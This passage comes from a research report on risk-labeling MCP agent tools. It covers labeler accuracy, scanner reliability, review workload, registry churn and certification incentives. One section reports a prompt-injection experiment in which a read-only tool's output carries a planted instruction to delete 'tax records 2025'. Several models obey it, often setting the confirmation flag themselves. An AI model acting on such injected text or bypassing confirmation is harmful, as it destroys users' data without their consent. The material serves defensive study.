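One researcher then labeled a random 150 tools without seeing the final labels. The researcher's level matched exactly for 60.0 percent of the tools and came within one level for 77.3 percent. The second figure is worse than it sounds, because about 94 percent of the final labels are level 1 or 2, and a program that always answered "2" would come within one level of 98 percent of them. The team also calculated weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes answers more heavily the further off they are, and got 0.362.

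All three models agreed exactly on 72 percent of the tools, more often than the researcher agreed with the final labels. Agreement among models that read the same text is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. The large disagreements mostly involved tools with vague descriptions of access to personal, financial or health data, which the researcher rated as riskier. A second person might have rated them differently, so the check can't show who was right. But neither people nor models can recover details that a description leaves out.

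These studies used different tools, scales and checks, so the gap between a kappa of 0.75 for code and 0.362 for text doesn't measure how much reading the code helps. A fair test would have the same labelers classify the same tools once from the description and once from the code, which none of these studies did.

### Labels from observed behavior

Running a tool in a sandbox can show what its text leaves unclear, but only if the test creates the right conditions. *MCP-SandboxScan* reports that many real tools need particular inputs, login details or existing data before they show any informative behavior. Its system could run only some of the servers in a sample of 100 repositories, and it had more trouble with projects that contained examples or partial integrations than with dedicated servers.

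A labeler can use a tool's code to choose which tests to run. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a program that looks for security flaws through which an attacker's input can reach a dangerous operation. The program traces possible paths in the code, then prompts an agent to call the tool, adjusting the prompts until the input reaches the operation. It raised no false alarms on a set of servers with no known flaws of this type, because it reports a flaw only after a test confirms it. But it missed flaws it wasn't designed to look for, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

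A labeler could use the same combination for risk labels. It would find the line in `export_note` that opens a network connection, work out which inputs lead there, and call the tool with a sample note. This would give strong evidence of an upload. The accuracy of a "safe" label would still depend on how thoroughly the labeler had searched the code.

### What scanner alerts are worth

Security scanners already judge many servers, but their results would probably make unreliable labels. Chen and colleagues examined existing scanners using MCPZoo, the collection of 64,611 different servers. The scanners rated 96.89 percent of the servers as risky, but their results were inconsistent with one another, and fewer than half of the alerts in the hand-checked sample mentioned earlier were correct.

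*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a similar figure for the scanner in its census. One person checked 294 alerts, 42 from each of seven types, and judged 56 percent correct. The true share may be somewhat higher because the checker counted undecidable cases as false alarms.

Checking the alerts with a different model removes many of them. For *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro used a Gemini-based agent to search the code of about 19,000 MCP servers, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent, based on the same model, removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000. The company then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted only 438, or 19 percent. This last agent may have rejected real flaws, so the other 81 percent were not necessarily false alarms.

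Scanners for agent *skills*, packages of instructions and code that an agent can load, also disagree. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), 35,600 skills in a public catalog were flagged by at least one of three scanners, but only 468 were flagged by all three. Agreement between each pair of scanners, measured by kappa, was between 0.045 and 0.082, barely above chance. *After the Party* (2026) found a similar pattern in skills for the OpenClaw agent, with 24,148 listings flagged by at least one scanner and 446 by all three.

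The scanners disagree partly because they check for different things. In the ClawHub data, VirusTotal flagged 73 percent of the skills that the registry classed as malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 7 percent of those, but 75 percent of the skills classed as merely suspicious. The number of scanners that flag a skill is therefore a poor measure of its risk, and a host needs information about what each scanner checks for.

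*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that reads only tool lists, using lists from 1,907 agent sessions in an experiment where attackers had tampered with MCP servers. The scanner caught 15.9 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 16.3 percent of the harmless cases, so its alerts were essentially useless for telling which sessions were under attack. It missed instructions that the attackers had reworded and changes that affected only the code. The test ran the scanner in its offline mode, which uses fixed text patterns, so its other modes may do better.

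### What a 90 percent accurate labeler gets wrong

The share of a labeler's warnings that are right depends on both its accuracy and how common destructive tools are. In the 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues audited, 319 of 1,519 tools (21 percent) were destructive. The sample over-represents popular repositories, so this figure is only a rough guide to the whole registry.

Suppose a host has 1,000 tools with the same mix, 210 destructive and 790 harmless, and a labeler classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It flags 189 destructive tools and 79 harmless ones, so 71 percent of its 268 warnings are right. The 21 destructive tools it misses make up 2.9 percent of the 732 it labels safe, and they would run without a prompt.

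If only 5 percent of the tools were destructive, the same labeler would flag 45 destructive tools and 95 harmless ones. About two thirds of its warnings would be false, even though it was as accurate as before on each kind of tool.

A host could ask two labelers and prompt the user if either flags a tool. The table shows the results for the original 1,000 tools, assuming the labelers make mistakes independently.

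| Method | Destructive tools missed | Harmless tools flagged | Tools that cause a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every tool as destructive | 0 | 790 | 1,000 |
| One labeler, 90% accurate | 21 | 79 | 268 |
| Two such labelers, prompt if either flags the tool | 2 | 150 | 358 |

The second labeler appears to be worth the extra prompts, since it catches 19 of the 21 missed tools. But this result assumes that the two labelers make errors independently, which is false if both read the same misleading description. A second labeler is more useful if it examines a different kind of evidence. Like the earlier counts of hints, these figures don't account for how often agents call each tool.

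### Effects that depend on the call

For some tools, the only accurate label describes the worst case. A database tool named `run_sql`, for example, runs any command the agent writes. One call may look up a customer's address, and the next may delete the customer table. Because at least one possible call is destructive, the tool has to be labeled destructive, and a host that relies on the label has to prompt the user for every call. If an agent makes 40 lookups and then one deletion, the user would see 41 prompts and might well approve the deletion out of habit.

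A per-call classifier can distinguish most lookups from deletions because its input includes the command. It can still mislabel a command that looks like a lookup but calls a stored database function that changes data.

The effect of a call can also depend on information that is in neither the label nor the inputs. For example, a `save_file` tool creates a new file if the name is free but overwrites the old file if the name is taken. To tell which will happen, someone has to check the folder when the tool is called.

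Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their levels describe a tool without regard to particular calls or the system it runs on, and they leave those risks to later checks. A fixed label also can't show whether the user needs the tool. When the team used its labels to keep risky tools out of the five that an agent could choose from, the share of tools at level 3 or above fell from 19 to 7 percent on UltraTool. But the drop came partly from hiding tools that users needed. For tasks that required a tool at level 3 or above, the chance that a suitable one was among the five fell from 66 to 40 percent.

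### Risks that depend on the session

Accurate labels on single tools can miss dangers such as the "lethal trifecta." *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes another, in which a weather tool returns text containing a malicious payload and a file tool then writes it to disk.

Yao and colleagues tested a similar attack by extending their `delete_note` experiment. The user again wanted "old draft" deleted, but the agent also had to call a read-only tool, `list_notes`, whose output ended with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" too. They tested five low-cost models in the four SDKs from the earlier test and worded the planted instruction in four ways, including as a message from the notes' owner and as an error message.

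DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the tax records. The other four models deleted them in 479 of 960 runs. GPT-4o-mini deleted them in 215 of its 240 runs and Gemma 4 in only 10. In a third of the runs, the server's only protection was a correct destructive hint on `delete_note`, and every attempted deletion succeeded because the SDKs did not act on the hint. In the other runs, the tool required a confirmation flag, which the models usually set themselves.

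The labels in this experiment were correct. A host that acted on the destructive label would have shown the user a prompt with the title "tax records 2025", and the user could have refused. The read-only label on `list_notes` did not indicate that the tool's output could contain instructions from an attacker. A "returns untrusted text" label would indicate this, but to use it, the host would have to track where the text went next.

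Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, describe a system from ByteDance that does this. It uses a registry of tools, with a mechanism for generating entries automatically. An entry lists a tool's inputs and outputs along with side effects that an agent's record of calls wouldn't show. For the `git_clone` tool, for example, the entry states that the address of a code repository leads to a new folder on the user's machine. The system then checks each session as follows:

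1. It gives data a confidentiality level, for how secret it is, and an integrity level, for how far to trust it.
2. When the agent combines data from several sources, the result takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.
3. Before a tool runs, the system looks for secret data on its way to a less confidential place, and for untrusted data that would influence a step requiring trusted input. It blocks the call if it finds either.

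With the right entries, the system could control exports according to how private each note is, as in Doshi and colleagues' design. If the entry for `delete_note` required trusted input, the system would also prevent text in a saved web page from triggering that tool.

The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with planted attacks. The attack success rate fell from 41 to 3 percent, and the task completion rate when there was no attack fell from 73 to 72 percent. These results are for the whole system, including a language model that infers which text led to which call, so they don't measure how many of the automatically generated entries were correct. Wang and colleagues also assume that tools behave as specified. A registry entry that repeated the author's description of `export_note` would therefore let the upload through.

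## How much work is it to label the tools and keep the labels current?

Even a labeler that never made a mistake would have three kinds of work. It would have to label the *backlog* of tools that nobody has labeled yet, label *arrivals* on newly published servers, and notice *changes* that can make an existing label wrong. It would clear the backlog only once, but arrivals and changes continue for as long as people publish servers, so they determine how large a permanent staff would need to be.

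### How fast the registry is growing

Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the official registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the registry saved between 30 April and 28 July. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in that earlier period, a similar rate of about 174 a day.

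AI coding tools are probably one reason for the growth. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched the development histories of 19,388 MCP servers for traces of these tools. The share of new servers that showed traces in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Publishing a server now takes less human effort, but checking one by hand does not.

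A labeler can't fully examine every server it receives. In Afsar's random sample of local servers, 37.5 percent failed to complete the opening exchange of messages and 13.3 percent needed credentials. The labeler can usually still read their code, but to run a server that needs credentials, it would first have to open an account with the service the server connects to. Some broken servers can be repaired. The MCPZoo researchers used AI agents to do this and got more than half of their collection running.

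Servers available only remotely are a bigger obstacle because the registry gives an address for them but no package. A labeler may therefore have no code to read unless the author has published it elsewhere. By 22 August, these servers made up 49.7 percent of the registry, up from 42.6 percent 39 days earlier. Their tool lists are easier to get than their code. None of the servers that responded to Trofimov and Novikov required a login to list its tools, although nearly half of the addresses gave no usable response.

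Some remote servers also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 working servers on the public internet in July and found 41.6 percent of them gone about three days later. It drew on eleven sources, including internet scans and code-hosting sites, so the rate may differ for servers in the official registry. Registry entries rarely disappear. Bharti found only 133 missing at the end of the 89-day study, so a labeler who works through the registry in order could spend a lot of time on servers that no longer run.

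### An estimate for human reviewers

No published study appears to have timed people labeling MCP tools, so any estimate of the labor needs an assumption about speed. The following one assumes that:

- 195 new servers arrive each day
- each has 14.2 tools, the average among the local servers that Afsar got running
- a reviewer needs five minutes per tool, enough to read its definition and look through short code but not to test it
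- a reviewer works eight hours a day.

The daily work on arrivals is then:

195 servers × 14.2 tools × 5 minutes ≈ 13,850 minutes ≈ 231 hours

That is enough work for 29 full-time reviewers. The registry grows on weekends too, so if reviewers work five days a week, the labeler needs about 40.

The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on the time per tool. At one minute, which might be enough to read a short description, six reviewers could keep up. At 30 minutes, which might allow a simple sandbox test, the labeler would need 173. The number of tools per server is less uncertain. The remote servers that Trofimov and Novikov studied averaged about 20 tools each, or 15 without the largest publisher's servers.

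The backlog is about 343,000 tools if the same average applies to all 24,135 servers. Labeling them at five minutes each would take 28,600 hours. The 29 reviewers could finish in about four months if they ignored all new servers.

Relabeling servers that change could take even more time than labeling new ones. According to Bharti, about 1.47 percent of servers' registry records change on a typical day. A record includes the server's version number, and many of the changes come from new releases. If a label applies only to the exact package that the labeler examined, each release voids the labels of all the server's tools. At August's registry size, that would mean relabeling about 355 servers a day.

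| Part of the work | Tools | Hours at 5 minutes per tool | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 343,000, once | 28,600, once | 29 for about four months |
| Arrivals | 2,770 a day | 231 a day | 29 |
| Changes, if every tool on a changed server needs a new label | 5,040 a day | 420 a day | 52 |

The last row is close to a worst case, because a record can change without a new release and a release may affect only a few tools. A program could compare the old and new code and send reviewers only the tools that the changes might affect. If it sent them one tool in ten, five reviewers could handle the changes.

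All these figures assume reviewers can examine every server. If they can examine only half, the work falls by half, but the other servers stay unlabeled.

### Reusing labels

Afsar's data suggest that labelers would save very little time by reusing labels for copies of the same tool, if they found the copies by matching text. Only 10 of the 2,766 tools repeated another tool's name and description exactly. After removing those repeats, Afsar found no closely similar wording between tools on different servers.

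Matching tools by their code might work better than matching them by their descriptions, because developers who copy a tool's code may rewrite its description. Afsar cites a study that found widespread copying of code among MCP repositories. A labeler would still have to check each copy for harmful additions.

A labeler can also save time on large publishers by checking a sample of their tools. The publisher that dominates Trofimov and Novikov's census has 44,227 tools, which would take about 3,700 hours to label one by one. Checking the publisher's own hints on a random sample of 300 would take 25 hours. If all 300 had correct hints, the labeler could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the publisher's tools were mislabeled.

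But 1 percent of this collection is still more than 400 tools. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a publisher who hides one harmful tool among thousands of harmless ones, because a sample of 300 has only about a 0.7 percent chance of including it. Sampling is therefore better suited to publishers the labeler already has reason to trust.

### Letting software do most of the labeling

In Stein's study, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 177,436 tools by whether they gather information, analyze it or act on something outside the agent. At five minutes per tool, the same job would have taken one person about eight years of full-time work. Fourteen people each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with them 81 percent of the time.

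An action tool isn't necessarily destructive, so these categories would need further work to serve as risk labels. The model also relied on tool descriptions in the servers' README files, so misleading documentation was a problem for it, as it is for any labeler that reads only text.

Two models could label every new tool, with people reviewing only the tools on which the models disagree and a random 5 percent of the rest. When Yao and colleagues had two models read source code, the models disagreed in 11 percent of cases on whether a tool was destructive. At that rate, people would review about 430 of each day's 2,770 new tools. This would take 36 hours of work a day and require between four and five reviewers, instead of the 29 needed to review every tool.

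Models save reviewers less work when tool descriptions are vague, as many are in the UltraTool collection. Three models failed to agree on 54 percent of the tools there. At that rate, the same procedure would send about 1,560 tools a day to people and require 16 reviewers. Server authors could cut this work considerably by writing clearer descriptions.

Automation also leaves some errors uncorrected. The random sample lets the labeler estimate how often both models make the same mistake, but reviewers correct only the mistakes in the sample.

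### Labeling only the tools that people use

A labeler could also skip the servers that hardly anyone uses. Stein collected download counts from npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools. "Official" servers, which registered companies such as Stripe and GitHub publish for their own products or for wider use, accounted for 58 percent of the 78 million downloads. These servers had only 8,469 tools, less than 5 percent of the tools in Stein's whole collection.

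At five minutes per tool, one reviewer could label all the official tools in about 88 working days. Labeling every tool on the servers that have download data would take about 3,540 hours, or two years of work for one person. A university lab or a small company could manage that, but it would still have to keep up with new releases.

A labeler could also keep up with new servers by waiting until each reached some number of installations before examining it. If one new server in 50 reached that number, about four a day would need labels, which is less than a day's work for one reviewer. Users of the unlabeled servers would see more prompts if their hosts followed MCP's cautious defaults.

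Download counts are only a rough guide to use, however, because they record installations rather than tool calls. A server that someone installs once and uses every day counts for less than one that an automated system reinstalls on each new machine. The counts also leave out remote servers, including the connectors in chat assistants such as Claude. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software and IT servers accounted for 90 percent of downloads, compared with 80 percent of uses on Smithery, a registry whose counts include remote servers.

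Stein doesn't report how many servers account for, say, 80 percent of downloads. A labeler would need that figure, or preferably host makers' counts of actual tool calls, to decide how many servers to label.

The most popular tools are among the hardest to label usefully. Stein classified servers as general-purpose if they give an agent access to an open-ended environment, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. These servers account for 14 percent of the tools but 45 percent of the downloads. A tool that can run any command is quick to label as destructive, but that label doesn't reduce the number of prompts the user sees, so labeling popular tools would mainly benefit the other 55 percent of downloads.

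Popular servers are also more likely to offer tools that take actions than tools that look things up. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. By that measure, action tools account for 65 percent of downloads, up from 27 percent in November 2024, although they are only 36 percent of published tools. Saving labor by labeling mostly harmless lookup tools would therefore cover a shrinking share of use.

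### How often registry entries change

Bharti measured how long registry information stays current by computing two hashes for each server in each copy of the registry, one of the server's whole record and one of the short description in that record. A group of servers counted as changed if their hashes differed from the starting value at any point in the following days.

| Time since the start | Whole record changed | Description changed |
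|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable because three separate 30-day periods gave similar results, between 11.4 and 12.3 percent for whole records. The 89-day figures come from overlapping groups of servers that were already in the registry near the start of the study.

The 30-day figure may seem low, given that 1.47 percent of records change per day. If every day's changes affected a fresh random selection of servers, the share changed after 30 days would be:

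1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36 percent

The true share is a third of that because the same servers keep changing. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow for long enough, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5 percent produced 61 percent of all changes. A server that changes ten times in a month counts only once toward the share of servers with outdated labels, but the labeler may have to review it ten times.

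Despite this concentration, rechecking only the 5 percent of servers that had changed most often would have caught just 19 to 22 percent of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed later. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes during the first 44 days of the study, and separately during the first 60, and then checking which ones changed afterward.

Past behavior did help to predict changes. Of the servers that changed their description in the first half of the study, 13.8 percent did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8 percent of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description, about as many as the 609 that a 5 percent recheck would cover. The ranking gave almost no information about the remaining 95 percent of servers, which accounted for most of the later changes.

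The ranking also missed servers that joined the registry later. With those included, the recheck caught only about 9 to 12 percent of the servers whose descriptions changed. New servers change unusually often. Among servers that Bharti could follow through their first ten weeks, record changes fell from 20.2 to 6.9 per 1,000 servers per day. A labeler could avoid some repeated work by waiting a few weeks before labeling a new server with few users.

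### Content binding and full sweeps

Bharti recommends two measures instead of the ranking. The first is *content binding*, which ties each judgment to a hash of the exact text that the labeler judged. The second is to reexamine the whole catalog on a fixed schedule. Bharti proposes them for registry descriptions, but a database of tool labels could use them like this:

1. The labeler saves each label with the tool's hashes, as in the sample record for `export_note`.
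2. Every few hours, a program downloads the current registry and tool lists and computes the hashes again.
3. If a tool's hashes match, its label stays in use. If they don't, the program withdraws the label unless it is a warning, and adds the tool to a queue for review.
4. The program also adds every tool without a label to the queue.
5. Once a week or once a month, the labeler judges every tool again, even if its hashes haven't changed. This *full sweep* catches tools that the program missed and limits how old a label can get.

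The program has to prepare the text exactly the same way each time. In one of Bharti's comparisons, 34 of 781 apparent changes were false because one program removed spaces around the text before hashing it and the other didn't.

Content binding creates little work if only changes to descriptions matter. Bharti counted about 39 of these a day across the entire registry in the last 30 days of the study. Full sweeps take much more work. For a registry of about 19,000 servers, Bharti calculates that a labeler would have to judge 2,700 servers a day for a weekly sweep, or 630 a day for a monthly one. Under the earlier assumptions, doing this by hand would take about 400 reviewers for a weekly sweep and 93 for a monthly one, so a labeler would realistically need software to do full sweeps.

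Bharti also runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions, and checked its stored judgments against the current registry. Of 18,543 judgments, 747 (4 percent) applied to descriptions that were no longer published. In 368 of these cases, the server's publisher changed the description after the scanner judged it. In the other 379, the description was already out of date because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. Content binding finds both kinds, but a labeler also has to prevent the second by reading a recent copy. Bharti's scanner now no longer uses copies more than 24 hours old.

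Only 13 of the 747 judgments had passed their expiry date. A host that relied on expiry dates alone would have kept using nearly all of them. These counts come from one private system, so other researchers can't check them or tell whether other scanners have the same problem.

### Changes that a hash can't detect

Bharti's change rates are for registry entries, and the registry limits a server's description to 100 characters. Bharti didn't observe the tool definitions that servers send to hosts, or what the tools do. The share of tool labels that go out of date in a month could therefore be much higher than 3.3 percent, and Bharti knows of no study that has measured it.

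Some indirect evidence suggests that tool lists grow. In Bharti's data, 861 servers state their number of tools in the registry description. Publishers changed that number 265 times during the study and raised it 248 times, for a net increase of 2,435 tools. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. These counts are the publishers' own claims, but they suggest that both new and existing servers will add to the number of unlabeled tools.

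Labels are harder to keep current for hosted servers, because outsiders can hash a tool's definition but not the code behind it. If the author of a hosted notes server added the upload to `export_note` after a labeler had cleared the tool, the hash would still match and hosts would keep using the outdated label.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this kind of change after an audit among the threats to MCP. Its remedies include signed tool definitions and packages identified by a hash of their contents. These would help only with servers that users download, where the host could check that it was running the approved package.

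A full sweep would catch some of these changes. If `search_notes` began deleting notes, a labeler who ran it again on sample notes would notice. The labeler would miss the new upload by `export_note` because the tool's response doesn't show it. Labels for hosted tools should therefore expire sooner than labels for downloaded packages, but any particular expiry period is a guess without data on how often hosted code changes.

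### What happened to the US vulnerability database

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has fallen behind on a similar job. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known security flaws under their CVE numbers. Its analysts add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST calls this "enrichment" and used to aim to do it for every flaw.

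According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. The agency enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

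On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw. It still lists them all but gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. It moved the backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and will return to them only as resources allow. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular flaw.

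NIST made two other changes that save work by relying more on information from others, and a tool labeler would be tempted to copy them. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw has supplied one. It also stopped reanalyzing every enriched flaw whose record later changed, and now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects its analysis. A tool labeler who copied the first change would accept the server author's hint whenever there is one, which would defeat much of the purpose of labeling tools independently.

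The MCP registry's volume is far larger, with an estimated 2,770 new tools a day compared with about 115 flaws a day in NIST's record year. Labeling a tool as read-only or destructive should usually take less analysis than assessing a security flaw, but anyone trying to label the whole registry by hand would probably need to prioritize from the first day.

A backlog of tool labels could do less harm than NIST's backlog of unanalyzed software flaws. Software with an unanalyzed flaw remains as exposed as it was before. If the host follows MCP's defaults, an unlabeled tool causes an extra prompt, which takes users' time but still lets them refuse. In hosts with no approval step, a backlog would make no difference.

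## Who has reason to label honestly, and who answers for a wrong label?

A labeler with enough staff to keep up could still publish wrong labels if it gained from them. A label can be too lenient, as when `export_note`'s author calls the tool read-only, or too strict, as when a scanner warns users about a harmless search tool. The two errors benefit and harm different people.

| Labeler | Gains if the label is too lenient | Gains if it is too strict | Who bears the harm | Who can correct it |
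|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server author | Fewer prompts for its own tool | Very little | Users | The author, or a host or administrator who overrides the hint |
| Host maker | Fewer interruptions, a larger catalog | Less blame after an accident, an edge for its own tools | Users, and server authors if it is too strict | The host maker |
| Administrator | Fewer complaints from staff | Less blame after an accident | The organization | The administrator |
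| Scanner company or registry | Fees, if server authors pay for labels | Sales, if worried customers pay for protection | Users and server authors | The company, or a court |
| Volunteers | Nothing, unless they have ties to the server | Nothing, unless they have ties to a rival | Users and server authors | Other volunteers |

### Which of these motives are documented

Most entries in the table are inferences from who gains and who loses. No published study appears to have measured how these incentives affect the labels on agent tools.

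Server authors have a documented incentive to label falsely, but there is no documentation of whether it affects their labels. Anthropic's directory rules allow a read-only hint to remove a prompt in Claude, so an author could benefit from a false one there. But many authors omit reassuring hints that would be true, which looks more like neglect than cheating. One explanation is that authors gain little from hints while so many hosts ignore them. If more hosts start skipping prompts because of hints, authors will have more to gain from false ones, which may then become more common.

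Anthropic, itself a host maker, has also documented wanting fewer prompts, in discussing its per-call classifier. That doesn't show that its labels are too lenient. A host maker also has a reason to label carefully, because it will lose customers if its assistant deletes their files. The idea that host makers relax their labels to fill a catalog, or favor their own tools over a rival's, is an inference.

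Administrators have the strongest reason to label accurately, because their own organization suffers whether a label is too strict or too lax. The person who sets the labels may still lean toward strictness, because she could lose her job over a leak, while unnecessary prompts would inconvenience a few hundred colleagues. This is also an inference.

Scanner companies that sell protection can profit when their labels alarm people. The best evidence is an allegation in a lawsuit, described below, that one security company labeled a rival's program a "threat" and put a button for buying its own program next to the label. False alarms from scanners don't prove this motive, because crude text matching also produces them. A company that charges server authors for a seal of approval has the opposite motive, to understate risk, and this is well documented for website seals.

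Volunteers who mislabel a tool lose almost nothing except some reputation. This makes them hard to bribe with fees, but also gives them little reason to revisit a label they got wrong.

### A seal that untrustworthy websites were more likely to have

One argument for third-party labels is that an outsider has less reason to mislead users than the server's author does. TRUSTe, one such outsider, certified websites' privacy practices for an annual fee and let certified sites display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal in January 2006 with sites that didn't.

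Edelman studied about half a million of the most visited websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to each web form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. He counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

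| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Edelman used Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should make a visitor more confident. The condition is

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For the seal to be a sign of trustworthiness, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In the table, 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew only that a site had the seal should therefore have trusted the site less.

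Economists call this *adverse selection*. Dishonest sites gain a lot from looking honest, so they have the most reason to apply for a seal that is easy to get. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of address, and when he compared only sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. The problem seems to have grown over time. By his measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 on the full list in January 2006, though he had to judge the older lists by how the sites behaved later.

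TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, since it earned a fee only when it certified a site. It relied mostly on sites' own statements and users' complaints. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of the study and, by its own account, none of them required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something before certification. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier can turn away one applicant in eight and still attract applicants who are worse than average.

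A better objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor didn't test sites against TRUSTe's rules, which put no limit on how many emails a site sent or what its downloads contained. A site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study therefore shows that the seal misled anyone who took it as a general sign of safety, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard. Edelman also disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

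BBBOnLine's competing privacy seal program charged similar fees without the same result. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data (about 1 percent) were untrustworthy, although the sample was too small for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Taking money from the sites it judged evidently didn't force a certifier to be lax. But the stricter process was slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the program to new applicants.

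Edelman's result applies most directly to a "reviewed" badge that server authors apply for. A false badge could bring a larger reward than a false website seal did, because a seal persuades only some visitors, while a host that trusts a badge removes the prompt for every user. A labeler can avoid this kind of selection by labeling every tool it can reach, whether or not the author asks. Users could still misread the label, taking "verified publisher" to mean "safe tool", just as visitors took a privacy seal for a promise about spyware.

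### Auditors whom the factories couldn't choose

The Indian state of Gujarat tried a different arrangement for auditors of industrial pollution. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an independent private firm to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because a firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could revoke its license for a false report.

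In practice, plants shopped for lenient auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

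- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the fee covered the work and didn't depend on the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these *back-checks* most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

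The researchers also had some of the other plants back-checked near the end of the trial, without telling those plants' auditors in advance. The first two rows below cover particles in chimney smoke, and the last covers all the pollutants together.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
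| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles, but 59 percent of the back-check readings were above it. The trial's new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the new system rather than from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

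About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the drop depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11.

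Every plant in the new system got all four parts, so the trial can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomize that change. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could still take a bribe, and back-checks would be less effective if plants could keep choosing auditors known for leniency.

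TRUSTe and the auditors in the old Gujarat system were separate organizations from the companies they checked, but neither was reliable. The Gujarat trial changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their work. Host makers could copy this by paying into a fund that assigns tools to labelers at random, pays a flat fee large enough to cover a sandbox test, and has someone else relabel one tool in five. With 2,770 new tools a day, about 554 would be relabeled daily. That would take six more reviewers at five minutes per tool, or 35 at half an hour.

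The results would transfer only in part. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors. Their trial corrected dishonesty, whereas many wrong labels probably come from careless reading or vague definitions. A back-check also works only if the checker can see what the labeler missed. The engineering colleges took their own readings at the same chimney outlet, but a labeler and a checker who both tested `export_note` on a remote server would both miss the upload and still be paid in full.

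Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the trial it had disconnected water or electricity at about one in ten. Nobody has that kind of power over server authors. The closest equivalent is a host, which can prompt the user on every call to a badly labeled tool or drop the tool's server from a directory. A server author might remove a hidden upload to avoid losing users that way, but no one has tested this.

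### When a software maker sues over a warning

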